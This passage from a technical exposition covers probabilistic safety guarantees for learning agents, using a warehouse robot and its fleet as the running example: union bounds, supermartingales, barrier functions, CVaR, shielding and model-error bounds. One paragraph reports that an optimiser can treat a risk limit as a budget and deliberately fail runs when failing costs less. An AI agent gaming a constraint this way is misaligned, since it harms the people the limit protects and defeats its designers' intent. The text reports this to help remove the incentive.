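Dividing δ into small shares also requires accurate probability estimates. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor for deployed AI systems that tracks risk from three sources (data, hardware and models) over T steps. With equal shares, each source gets δ/(3T) per step, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000. The paper's theorem requires that any underestimate of the probability of a violation be at most this amount. Checking an estimate that closely would take a lot of data.

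### Counting only the first failure

The union bound counts every failure in a run, but a single failure is enough to break a limit on q. An exact sum counts only the first:

q = Pr(first failure at step 1) + Pr(first failure at step 2) + …

This is an equality because a run can have only one first failure. If the robot's collisions are independent, the chance that the first one comes on move t is 10⁻⁴ × 0.9999^(t−1). Over 1,000 moves these chances add up to 0.095 instead of 0.1.

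Cordiano and colleagues build this sum into the model. They add a variable to the state that equals 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards, and another that equals 1 only at the step where the first violation happens. The expected total of the second variable is exactly q, so methods for expected-cost constraints can handle a limit on the probability of failure over the whole run. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses an unsafe state that the system can never leave, so the chance of being in that state at the end equals the chance of a failure at any time. Calculating either quantity in advance requires a model of how the state changes, whereas the union bound requires only a limit on each p_t.

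Schmid and colleagues also warn that a program that minimises cost may treat a risk limit as a budget and fail on purpose when failing costs less. In their example, one action costs nothing and always fails, while another costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required chance of success is 25 percent, the lowest-cost policy picks each action half the time, so it deliberately fails in half of its runs. Schmid and colleagues remove this incentive by counting only the cost of safe runs. Always choosing the second action is then also optimal, and it succeeds 50 percent of the time.

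In a simulation, a delivery robot using the standard method sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. With the new objective, the average energy used in successful deliveries fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

### Bounds that hold at every moment

Some bounds do not need to add up risks step by step. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its present value. A gambler's money in a series of fair or unfavourable games is an example. If such a quantity W starts at W₀ and never goes below zero, Ville's inequality gives

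Pr(W ever reaches λ) ≤ W₀ / λ.

This holds because a gambler who stops on reaching λ has expected money of at most W₀. That expectation is also at least λ times the chance of reaching λ, since the gambler's money is never negative. The chance of reaching λ is therefore at most W₀/λ, regardless of the number of games.

The warehouse engineers can use this to test a finished policy without fixing the number of shifts in advance. Suppose they start with W = 1, multiply it by 0.999/0.99 after each clean shift, and multiply it by 0.1 after each shift with a collision. If q is 1 percent or more, W is a supermartingale:

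0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 when q is exactly 1 percent, and the total is lower when q is higher.

The chance that W ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 percent. The engineers can check W after every shift and release the robot as soon as W reaches 20. Without collisions, this takes 332 shifts, slightly more than the 299 in the fixed test. A collision adds about 254 clean shifts to the number required, instead of ending the test as it would in the fixed test.

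### Barrier functions

The same inequality can bound the chance that a robot leaves a safe set within K steps. Engineers choose a barrier function h to measure the margin of safety. It is zero or more inside the safe set, negative outside it, and never higher than some maximum B. For the warehouse robot, h could be the distance to the nearest person minus a required gap, capped at B.

Suppose the controller ensures that the expected margin after each step is at least κ times the present margin, where κ is at most 1. Let h_k be the margin after k steps. Then

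W_k = B − κ^(K−k) × h_k

is a supermartingale that never goes below zero, and it exceeds B if the robot leaves the safe set. Ville's inequality gives

Pr(leaving the safe set within K steps) ≤ 1 − κ^K × h₀/B.

*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) contains a proof of this kind. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) explains that the bound depends on the fraction of the maximum margin that the robot starts with and rises towards 1 over time. If the robot starts with 99 percent of the maximum margin and κ is 0.9999, the bound is 10 percent for 1,000 steps and 64 percent for 10,000.

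With κ = 1 the bound would stay at 1 percent forever, but this condition is hard to meet. A robot at the maximum margin can only lose some of it, so the expected margin stays level only if disturbances vanish there, as they might for a robot parked in a charging bay.

A sharper bound also uses the size of the random changes in the margin. Suppose the margin never falls more than b below its expected value in one step, and its standard deviation per step is at most σ. With λ = κ^K × h₀/b and v = Kσ²/b², the chance of leaving the safe set is at most

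(v / (λ + v))^(λ + v) × e^λ.

For a starting margin of 1 metre, σ = 1 centimetre, b = 10 centimetres and κ = 1, the bound is less than 1 in 10 million for 100 steps, but rises to 2.1 percent for 1,000 steps and 62 percent for 10,000.

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this result to disturbances with no maximum size. They add a term K × ζ(b), where ζ(b) is a limit on the chance that a single step loses more than b. This is the union bound again, but for normally distributed disturbances b grows slowly with the number of steps, because ζ(b) falls as e^(−b²/(2σ²)). Keeping the added term below 0.001 takes a b of 5.3σ for 1,000 steps and 6.4σ for a million. The robot still needs a starting margin that is large compared with b, so a longer horizon requires more physical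 space.

The choice of κ matters more than this term. In their simulations, Kaypak and colleagues set κ to 0.95, which lets the expected margin shrink by 5 percent per step. The factor κ^K is 0.28 after 25 steps and 0.006 after 100. By 200 steps the bound is practically 1, but an episode of their goal-reaching task can last 2,000 steps. The simulated robots may be much safer than the bound implies, but the theorem does not prove that they are.

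### Endless horizons

If the chance of failure on the next step, given everything so far, never falls below some f > 0, then the chance of surviving T steps is at most (1 − f)^T. This bound tends to zero as T grows, so failure is eventually certain. With independent collisions and p = 10⁻⁴, the robot is more likely than not to have a collision within seven shifts. With p = 10⁻⁹, it takes about 693 million moves before a collision is more likely than not. The rule doesn't apply to the robot with the possible camera fault, because one safe move proves that the camera works, and the robot's risk then drops to zero.

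A guarantee with no end date therefore requires the chance of a first failure at each step to shrink fast enough that the sum of these chances stays within the limit, as Cordiano and colleagues point out. A chance that falls as 1/t² can satisfy this, but one that falls as 1/t cannot, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound.

Their example is a system that settles down, with disturbances that shrink as it does. Suppose its expected squared distance from the resting point starts at 1 and falls by 10 percent per step, and the system is unsafe only at a squared distance of 1,000 or more. By Markov's inequality, the chance of being unsafe is at most 1/1,000 at the start, and this bound falls by 10 percent per step, so the chances add up to at most 1 percent over an endless run. A robot that works among people never settles, so its engineers should state a finite horizon, such as its service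 life.

Other researchers keep an infinite horizon but give later steps less weight. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the chance that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a threshold. If each step costs at most 1, everything after step H adds at most γ^H/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is below 0.01 after 917 steps, so it is enough to check the first 917 steps against a threshold lowered by 0.01. But a collision at step 1,000 counts only about 0.00004 times as much as one at the start, even though it can injure a person just as badly.

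*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the separate tolerance at every step with a single requirement that the agent survive until a random stopping time. With γ = 0.999, the stopping time averages about 1,000 moves. A robot with p = 10⁻⁴ has a 91 percent chance of surviving until the stopping time, so it would meet a 90 percent requirement even though it is certain to collide eventually.

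### Why "eventually" defeats PAC learning

An endless horizon can also make a PAC guarantee impossible. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes an agent that has two actions and must eventually reach a goal. Each time the agent takes the first action, it has a small chance x of reaching the goal, and each time it takes the second, it has the same chance of falling into a trap with no exit. Otherwise, nothing changes. However small x is, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it always takes the first action and never reaches it if it always takes the second.

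Until the agent has seen one of these rare events, it can only guess which action is which. The chance of seeing one in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − x)^N. For x = 10⁻⁹ and a million tries, this is 0.1 percent. For any N the designer chooses, a small enough x makes this chance negligible, so no fixed number of tries is enough for every environment. The objective "never enter the trap" has the same problem.

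A finite horizon removes the difficulty. Over 1,000 steps, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per step changes the chance of success by at most one in a million, which is within any reasonable tolerance ε. Yang and colleagues prove that an objective in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", is PAC-learnable if and only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the "if" direction to other objectives. Roughly, an objective is PAC-learnable if the early part of a run determines the result to within any chosen tolerance and a program can calculate how long that part must be. Discounted costs meet this condition.

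Extra information can also restore the guarantee. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists earlier algorithms that must be given either the set of possible transitions or the smallest transition probability above zero. If engineers know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, they can rule out a particular transition with 95 percent confidence after 2,995 tries without seeing it. This is the same calculation as the zero-failure test. However, engineers rarely know the smallest probability in a real environment.

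*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) asks the user to choose a limit ℓ on a policy's expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps the policy takes to reach the target, with runs that never reach it counting as zero. This limit is the user's choice rather than a fact about the environment. The algorithm looks for a near-optimal policy among those within the limit. It can abandon runs much longer than ℓ because they are unlikely to reach the target later.

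Svoboda and colleagues also prove that the amount of experience an algorithm needs can grow in proportion to this distance. In a chain of ten states where each step has a 10 percent chance of moving the agent forward and otherwise returns it to the start, the distance is at least a billion steps. When users choose ℓ, they are in effect setting the finite horizon that "eventually" leaves unspecified.

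### A fleet of 1,000 robots

Suppose the company improves the robot until q is 0.001, a tenth of the limit on its certificate, and then runs 1,000 copies for 300 shifts each. For one robot, the union bound on the chance of any collision in that time is 30 percent, and the exact figure is 26 percent if shifts are independent. The fleet works 300,000 shifts, so the company should expect 300 shifts with a collision. If shifts are independent, the number will probably be between 265 and 335, and the chance of no collision at all is about 1 in 10¹³⁰.

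To have at most a 1 percent chance of any collision in the fleet, the company would need a q of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Proving this with a zero-failure test at 95 percent confidence would take about 90 million clean shifts, or 82 years with the whole fleet working three shifts a day.

The confidence parameter stays the same as the fleet grows, even though every shift adds to the accident risk. All the robots run the same policy, so one estimate of q covers the whole fleet. If a test showed with 95 percent confidence that q is at most 0.001, the company can be equally confident that the expected number of shifts with a collision is at most 300 out of 300,000.

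A shared policy can also make the robots fail together. Suppose collisions happen only because of a software fault, which has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in any shift and makes all 1,000 robots hit someone when it does. Each robot still has a q of 0.001, and the expected total is still 300 collisions. But the company now has a 74 percent chance of no collisions and a 26 percent chance of 1,000 or more.

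## Converting a failure probability into expected harm

The company should expect 300 collisions from its fleet, but q is 0.001, with the same bounds, whether those collisions cause 300 bruises or 300 deaths. To distinguish the two cases, the engineers have to assign a number to the severity of each outcome and calculate the expected harm, which is the sum of severity times probability over all outcomes.

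### The expected-harm inequality

The confidence parameter δ limits how often a promise is false, but not what happens when it is false. Suppose harm averages at most h when the promise holds, and can never exceed H. A bound on expected harm follows in three steps:

1. Let d be the true probability that the promise is false. Expected harm equals (1 − d) times the average harm when the promise holds, plus d times the average harm when it is false.
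2. The first average is at most h and the second is at most H, so expected harm is at most (1 − d)h + dH.
3. The guarantee ensures that d is at most δ. Since H is at least as large as h, replacing d with δ can only raise the total.

Therefore

expected harm ≤ (1 − δ)h + δH.

With δ = 0.01 and h = 1, the bound depends almost entirely on H:

| Worst possible harm, H | Bound on expected harm |
|---|---|
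| 100 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 100.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000.99 |
| Unlimited | None |

When H is a million, 99.99 percent of the bound comes from the 1 percent of cases in which the promise fails.

If H is unlimited, there is no bound on expected harm, however small δ is. For example, if the loss when the guarantee fails is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the average loss. The average is therefore infinite, and multiplying it by δ does not make it finite. A real robot cannot do infinite harm, but its engineers still need a figure for H. They usually have to get it from physical facts, such as the robot's weight and top speed, because tests are least likely to include the worst outcomes.

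By the earlier calculation, the chance of a collision under the warehouse certificate is at most 5.95 percent. If a shift with a collision causes at most H in harm and any other shift causes none, expected harm is at most 0.0595H per shift, or 595 when H = 10,000.

The inequality is pessimistic because it counts every failure as the worst possible one. If the average harm per failure is 50, the engineers could use 50 in place of H, even if the worst possible failure would cause a harm of a million. But they would need evidence for that average, and if the robot rarely fails, they would have few failures to examine.

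### Equal probabilities and equal averages

Two robots might each violate the safety limit in 1 percent of shifts. Each violation causes 10 units of harm for robot A and 10,000 for robot B. Both robots meet a requirement that the violation probability q be at most 1 percent, but the expected harm per shift is 0.1 units for A and 100 for B.

A limit of 0.1 on expected harm would accept A and reject B, but it ignores how the harm is distributed. Robot C scuffs the goods it carries and loses exactly 0.1 in every shift. Robot D has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 10,000 in each shift, and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected harm of 0.1 per shift, but the company can budget for C's losses, while D may kill someone.

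An expected-cost limit can favour the more dangerous option. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car that can reach its goal by two paths. The first has a lower average cost but a higher chance of a cost above 10, so it is the worse choice if a cost that high is catastrophic.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures from finance describe the bad end of a distribution. Let L be the loss in a run and β a small fraction, such as 5 percent. The value at risk (VaR) is

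VaR_β = the smallest η for which Pr(L > η) ≤ β.

Requiring VaR_β ≤ ℓ is the same as requiring Pr(L > ℓ) ≤ β, so a limit on VaR is a chance constraint. Jung and colleagues call it a quantile constraint.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction β of cases. Researchers usually calculate it with a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR_β = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / β }.

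For robot B with β = 5 percent, the minimum is at η = 0 and equals 100/0.05 = 2,000. Averaging the losses directly gives the same result, since one in five of B's worst 5 percent of shifts has a loss of 10,000 and the rest have none.

| Robot | Loss | Mean | VaR, worst 5% | VaR, worst 0.5% | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 1% of shifts | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
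| B | 10,000 in 1% of shifts | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 0.1 in every shift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 10,000 in 0.001% of shifts | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |

At 5 percent, VaR is zero for B and highest for C, the mildest of the four. VaR is a threshold and doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it, so it would still be zero for B if each failure caused a loss of a million. CVaR differs between A and B at both levels, but because it averages losses within the tail, it is the same for A and D at 5 percent.

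VaR can also mislead when a company adds risks together. Take two independent robots that each have a 0.6 percent chance of losing 10,000. At β = 1 percent, each has a VaR of zero. The chance that at least one fails is 1.2 percent, so the VaR of the pair is 10,000. A company could therefore meet a VaR limit by reporting on each robot separately. This would not work with CVaR, because the CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. Here the CVaR is 6,000 for each robot and about 10,000 for the pair. Chow and colleagues cite both weaknesses of VaR when they recommend CVaR for cases where rare losses can be large.

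CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same β, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the matching chance constraint. An expected-cost limit is a much weaker control on the tail. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the mean of a distribution generally gives no information about its tails, but Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, show that if costs are never negative, a mean cost of at most d keeps CVaR_β at or below d/β. This bound is loose, but not always by much. In the tests by Tetteh and Fleming, policies with a mean cost of 19 averaged 139 over their worst tenth of episodes, compared with a bound of 190.

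### One formula for all three limits

Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the three kinds of limit in a single form. If C is the total cost of a run, each one limits

the minimum over η of { E[f(C, η)] + g(η) },

with a different choice of f and g:

| Limit | f(C, η) | g(η) |
|---|---|---|
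| Expected cost | C | 0 |
| Chance constraint | 1 if C is at least the threshold, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| CVaR | max(C − η, 0)/β | η |

A chance constraint is an expected-cost constraint that assigns a cost of 1 to every failed run, however bad the failure. Engineers who choose a probability limit still assign a value to harm, and that value is the same for every failure.

The common form also makes it easy to change the limit in an existing algorithm. Many algorithms subtract a penalty from the agent's reward during training and raise the penalty's weight while the agent is breaking the limit. Tabas and colleagues changed only the penalty. They enforced a chance constraint with a penalty of 1 whenever the cost exceeded a threshold, and a CVaR limit with a penalty equal to the amount by which the cost exceeded it.

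Both changes were tested on two simulated agents whose targets lay outside the safe region. The first change brought the agents to a safe policy faster than the original penalty did. The second kept CVaR close to the intended level, while the original penalty made the agents too cautious and reduced their reward. The limits applied to the states the agents visited, with more weight on earlier states, so these limits do not cap the chance of a failure somewhere in a run.

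### How the limits compare in experiments

Jung and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals without touching obstacles, with a limit of 15 contacts per 1,000-step run. An algorithm that constrained the expected number of contacts kept the average near 15, but about 35 percent of its runs exceeded the limit. The researchers set their own quantile-constrained algorithm to exceed 15 in only 10 or 20 percent of runs, and it stayed close to the chosen target in all three tasks.

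WCSAC, an algorithm that constrains CVaR, met the target only in the simplest of the three tasks, even though a CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint. In that task, it earned less reward than the quantile method. Jung and colleagues attribute the failures to its assumption that costs follow a normal distribution, which can make its estimates of the tail badly wrong.

Chow and colleagues compared the limits on a purchasing problem. The price of an item doubles or halves at each step, and a buyer has to choose when to accept it. The researchers wanted the cost to stay below 3, either in at least 95 percent of runs (the chance constraint) or on average over the worst 5 percent (the CVaR constraint). One family of algorithms gave these results:

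| Limit in training | Mean cost | VaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
| CVaR | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |

The chance-constrained policy met its limit, but its worst 5 percent of runs had a higher mean cost than the worst 5 percent under the policy with no limit. The CVaR policy satisfied the same chance constraint at a lower mean cost, so the chance-constrained policy wasn't the best available. The algorithms find only local optima, so some of the difference may come from the search rather than the type of limit. With a second family of algorithms, the two constraints produced almost the same CVaR, 2.06 and 2.00.

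Montenegro and colleagues also found that results depended on the algorithm when they trained a simulated swimming robot with two methods. With one method, limiting risk led to lower costs than limiting the average cost, and CVaR led to the lowest costs among policies that still performed well. With the other, CVaR and chance constraints made little difference.

### Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization

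Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, enforce a chance constraint through the mean and standard deviation of the cost. If a cost C has mean μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality states that for any λ above zero

Pr(C ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²).

To keep the chance of exceeding a limit ℓ at or below β, it is enough that

ℓ − μ ≥ σ × √(1/β − 1).

For β = 2 percent the square root is 7, so the mean cost has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This condition is very cautious because it has to work for every distribution with a finite mean and variance. Any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the CVaR limit, and therefore the chance constraint.

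Tangri and Calliess compared their algorithm, Canary, with four others on three simulated tasks: a four-legged robot with a limited battery, a robot that must avoid hazards, and a walk across a partly icy lake. They trained each algorithm 30 times on each task and allowed at most 2 percent of runs to exceed the cost limit. The table gives the share of runs over the limit in the second half of training, followed by the average reward.

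| Algorithm | Limit | Battery | Hazards | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 69.4% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 1.00 |
| CPO | Chance constraint | 3.0% / 203 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 0.96 |
| CPPO | CVaR | 4.8% / 48 | 4.5% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 3.8% / 123 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 0.93 |
| Canary | Cantelli | 0.2% / 81 | 1.1% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 0.67 |

Canary was the only algorithm with an average below 2 percent on all three tasks. It met the limit in every training run on the battery task and in 87 percent of runs on the other two. But it gave up reward to do so. On the hazards task, CVaR-CPO met the limit just as often and earned 60 percent more reward.

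Canary also missed its own, stricter target on two tasks. The mean cost was supposed to be 7 standard deviations below the limit, but it was typically 6.1 below on the battery task and 5.0 below on the hazards task. The chance constraint still held because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative. If the costs had been normally distributed with the same means and standard deviations, the violation rates would have been around one in a billion and one in ten million. The real rates were about 2 million and 30,000 times higher, which supports Jung and colleagues' explanation of WCSAC's failures.

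These experiments don't show that one kind of limit is best. Two algorithms with the same CVaR limit had violation rates of 2 and 35 percent on the lake, so how well an algorithm estimates the tail can matter more than which limit it enforces. The targets were also all between 2 and 20 percent, far above what a company could accept for a machine that can kill people.

### Estimating the tail from few samples

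If the engineers test robot D for 10,000 shifts, they have a 90 percent chance of seeing no accident, in which case they would estimate its mean, VaR and CVaR as zero. If they do see an accident, they will estimate the mean at 1 or more, at least ten times its true value.

Tangri and Calliess measure this difficulty by the relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. With N runs, it grows in proportion to

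- 1/(pN) for the frequency of violations, where p is here the chance that a run violates the limit;
- 1/(βN) for CVaR, because only the worst fraction β of runs count;
- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli limit, where f is the share of runs with any cost at all.

In 1,000 runs with β = 2 percent, the CVaR estimate depends on only 20 of them. The battery robot uses some energy in every run, so f is 1 and the Cantelli limit uses all 1,000. But for a robot whose only costs come from collisions, f is the chance of a collision, and the Cantelli limit loses this advantage. Tangri and Calliess list this as a limitation of Canary.

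The problem remains even with a learned model of the cost distribution. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most the model's typical error (the root mean square error of its quantiles) divided by √β. At β = 1 percent, this bound allows that error to be up to ten times the model's typical error.

If the engineers can cap the harm from a failure, bounding the failure probability q and multiplying by the cap takes much less data than estimating mean harm directly. For losses between 0 and 10,000, estimating the mean to within 0.1 at 95 percent confidence takes about 15 billion shifts using Hoeffding's inequality. After 300,000 shifts without a failure, we can conclude with the same confidence that q is at most 1 in 100,000, so expected harm is at most 10,000 times that, or 0.1.

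### The case for limiting probabilities

A probability limit leaves nothing out when every failure is equally bad. If each failure causes harm K and the failure probability is q, expected harm is qK, so the two measures rank all policies in the same order. Chow and colleagues consider VaR particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. Jung and colleagues argue that an insurer setting a premium needs CVaR, while a company developing a driverless car needs to guarantee the probability of an accident. But car accidents vary in severity as much as warehouse collisions do. The argument is stronger if the engineers define failure narrowly, for example as a collision that causes a serious injury.

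With a probability limit, the company also doesn't have to decide how many bruises are as bad as a death. Reasonable people could give answers that differ a thousandfold, and the expected harm would differ almost as much. Combining reward and harm in one score raises the same problem. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the weights in such a score must be tuned carefully, and that the score does not guarantee that the agent will stay within any limit.

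An average also doesn't show how risk is divided among people. In a warehouse with 100 workers, one robot might give each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury per shift. Another might give the night cleaner a 1 in 1,000 chance and endanger nobody else. Both robots cause an average of 0.001 injuries per shift, but over 300 shifts the cleaner has a 26 percent chance of at least one injury, compared with 0.3 percent for each worker with the first robot. A limit on q would not distinguish between the robots either, because the chance that someone is hurt in a shift is about 0.1 percent with both. The company needs a separate probability limit for each person, such as 1 in 10,000 per shift, which would rule out the second robot.

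### The case for limiting expected harm

The main argument for using expected harm is that it accounts for severity. A chance constraint gives an agent no reason to limit the damage once a run has failed. If the warehouse robot has already hit someone, a second collision in the same shift raises the expected harm but not q. The same lack of incentive may have contributed to the high CVaR of the chance-constrained policy in the purchasing problem.

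Expected harm, like the expected number of failures, can also be summed over shifts and robots whether or not the failures are independent. A company can compare the total with the harm done by the workers or machines that the robots replace.

Expected-cost limits are also easier to compute with. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that in a small MDP with known transition probabilities, a policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so standard linear programming finds the best policy. The solution also shows, for each limit, how much reward the agent gives up to reduce the cost by one unit. CVaR limits usually break this linear structure. When the transition probabilities are unknown, methods such as Conformal Policy Control can still bound an expected loss.

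These arguments favour using expected harm if the company can agree on a scale for measuring harm and set a believable upper limit on the worst case. Otherwise, a limit on the probability of each serious outcome is easier to defend.

### Choosing δ from a harm budget

Papers often set δ to 0.05 or 0.01 by convention, but the right value depends on the stakes. If the company can accept an expected harm of at most B, the inequality requires

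δ ≤ (B − h) / (H − h).

When the promise rules out all harm, h is zero and this becomes δ ≤ B/H. If h is already as large as B, no value of δ is small enough. The engineers can apply this as follows:

1. Choose a unit of harm and a period. The examples here use one shift.
2. Find H, the worst harm possible in that period, from physical limits and not from the test record.
3. Set the budget B.
4. Calculate B/H, the ceiling on the total probability of failure.
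5. Divide the ceiling between the certified limit on q and the chance δ that the certificate is false. The two must add up to at most B/H. Most of it should go to q, because a smaller δ adds little to the length of a test.
6. If the test would take too long, reduce H.

With a budget of 0.1 per shift and H = 10, the ceiling is 1 percent. The original certificate, with its 1 percent limit on q and δ of 5 percent, allows an expected harm of 0.595 per shift, which exceeds the budget. A limit of 0.9 percent on q with δ = 0.1 percent meets the budget and requires 765 clean shifts, about eight and a half months for one robot working three shifts a day.

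If H is 10,000, the ceiling falls to 1 in 100,000. If it is divided in the same proportions, the test requires about 1.5 million clean shifts, which would take one robot 1,400 years. A lower top speed or a padded bumper that reduces H to 10 would do more than any feasible test.

The engineers can also set separate limits for minor and serious harm. Suppose they show that the chance of any collision is at most 0.5 percent per shift, and that the chance of a loss above 10 is at most 5 in a million. Expected harm is then at most

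0.005 × 10 + 0.000005 × 10,000 = 0.1,

which meets the budget even though H is still 10,000. They can test for minor collisions in the warehouse, but evidence for the second limit will have to come mostly from the design, such as a mechanical speed limiter with a known failure rate.

The period matters too, because a robot wrongly certified as safe remains unsafe in later shifts. A robot that loses 10 in every shift will lose 10,000 over 1,000 shifts if the company keeps using it. If the company withdraws the robot after its first collision, the total loss is 10, and the same budget for expected harm over the whole period allows a δ up to 1,000 times larger. When many robots share a policy, the company has to withdraw all of them at once to limit the loss this way.

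## Allowing for errors in the model behind the guarantee

A harm budget can require a failure probability so low that demonstrating it would take centuries of shifts without a failure. If the engineers have a model of the warehouse, meaning an MDP with every transition probability specified, a computer may be able to calculate q in minutes. The result is correct for the model, but its accuracy for the warehouse depends on the errors in those probabilities.

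### Probabilistic shielding

A shield is a program that stops a learning agent from taking actions that are too dangerous. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents one that keeps the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state within a limit set by the user, during and after training.

The shield first calculates β(s), the lowest possible chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s, assuming the agent does all it can to avoid one. In an unsafe state β is 1. In any other state,

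β(s) = the minimum over actions a of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × β(s′).

The usual way to solve this equation is to start with β at zero in the safe states and apply the equation repeatedly. The values then approach the answer from below, so stopping early understates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a method that also produces an upper bound, and build the shield from that bound.

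The agent starts with a risk allowance equal to the user's limit. On each move it chooses an action and assigns a new allowance to every state that might follow. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

- The average of the new allowances, weighted by the transition probabilities, is no higher than the present allowance.
- No state receives an allowance below its β.

The first condition prevents the allowance from rising on average, so the allowance is a supermartingale, like the gambler's money. The second requires it to be 1 in any unsafe state. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most the starting allowance.

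Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a junction with an allowance of 1 percent. In the states beyond it, β is 5 percent if a person is close by and 0.1 percent if the way is clear. The main aisle brings the robot close to someone 10 percent of the time, so it needs an allowance of 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.59 percent, and the shield accepts it. A shortcut brings the robot close to someone 30 percent of the time and needs 1.57 percent, so the shield won't let the robot always take it. But the robot may choose between the two at random and take the shortcut up to about 42 percent of the time, because that keeps the average within 1 percent.

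The shield doesn't require knowledge of the rewards, but it does require the probability of every transition that affects safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call it a strong assumption that these probabilities are known, and note that most shielding methods make it. In a version of the game Pacman, they could leave the coins out of the shield's model because coins have no effect on whether the ghost catches the player, but the model still had more than 100,000 states.

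In tests in six simulated environments, with limits between 0.1 and 5 percent and episodes of 40 to 1,000 steps, the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. Two standard algorithms for constrained learning also seemed to learn to stay within the limit, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. The shield had the correct probabilities in each case, so these results do not show what happens when the model is wrong.

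### How model errors add up

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the model puts the chance of a wheel slipping at 1 percent and the true chance is 1.01 percent, the distance is 0.0001. Let η (eta) be a limit on this distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one, for every state and action. The resulting error over T steps has a simple bound:

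1. Imagine a real robot and a simulated one that start in the same state and follow the same policy. It is possible to draw their next states together so that they match with probability at least 1 − η.
2. As long as they have matched so far, the same is true of the next move. They therefore match on all T moves with probability at least (1 − η)^T.
3. An event during those moves can happen to one robot and not the other only if they have stopped matching. The event's probability in the model therefore differs from its true probability by at most 1 − (1 − η)^T, which is at most Tη.

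Suppose the model gives a collision probability of 10⁻⁶ for a 1,000-move shift, and η is 10⁻⁴. Then Tη is 0.1, so the engineers can only claim that the true probability is at most about 0.1. Lowering the model's figure to 10⁻¹² would barely change this bound, because almost all of it comes from the model's possible error.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the key step in this argument and give an example in which the error is as large as the bound allows. In a version of that example for the robot, collisions never happen in the model, but each real move has a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. The true chance of a collision in a shift is then 9.5 percent, even though the model is off by only 10⁻⁴ on each move.

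The bound Tη is calculated as if every model error led to a collision, but most errors matter less than that. If the model slightly misjudges which of two empty aisles the robot will enter, for example, the collision probability hardly changes. Engineers who know which transitions are uncertain can therefore often calculate a smaller bound.

### The simulation lemma

The Tη bound is closely related to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved for their E3 algorithm. They needed to know how accurate an agent's model must be before the agent can plan with it. Take an MDP with N states in which no policy can earn more than G over T steps. The lemma states that the model predicts a policy's return to within ε if every transition probability and average reward in it is correct to within a margin of order

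(ε / (NTG))².

The proof sets aside runs that pass through very rare transitions, then shows that the model gives every other run nearly the right probability. For this accuracy, the agent has to visit each state a number of times that grows as (NTG/ε)⁴. With 100 states, 1,000 steps, G = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10²⁸ visits per state, ignoring constant factors.

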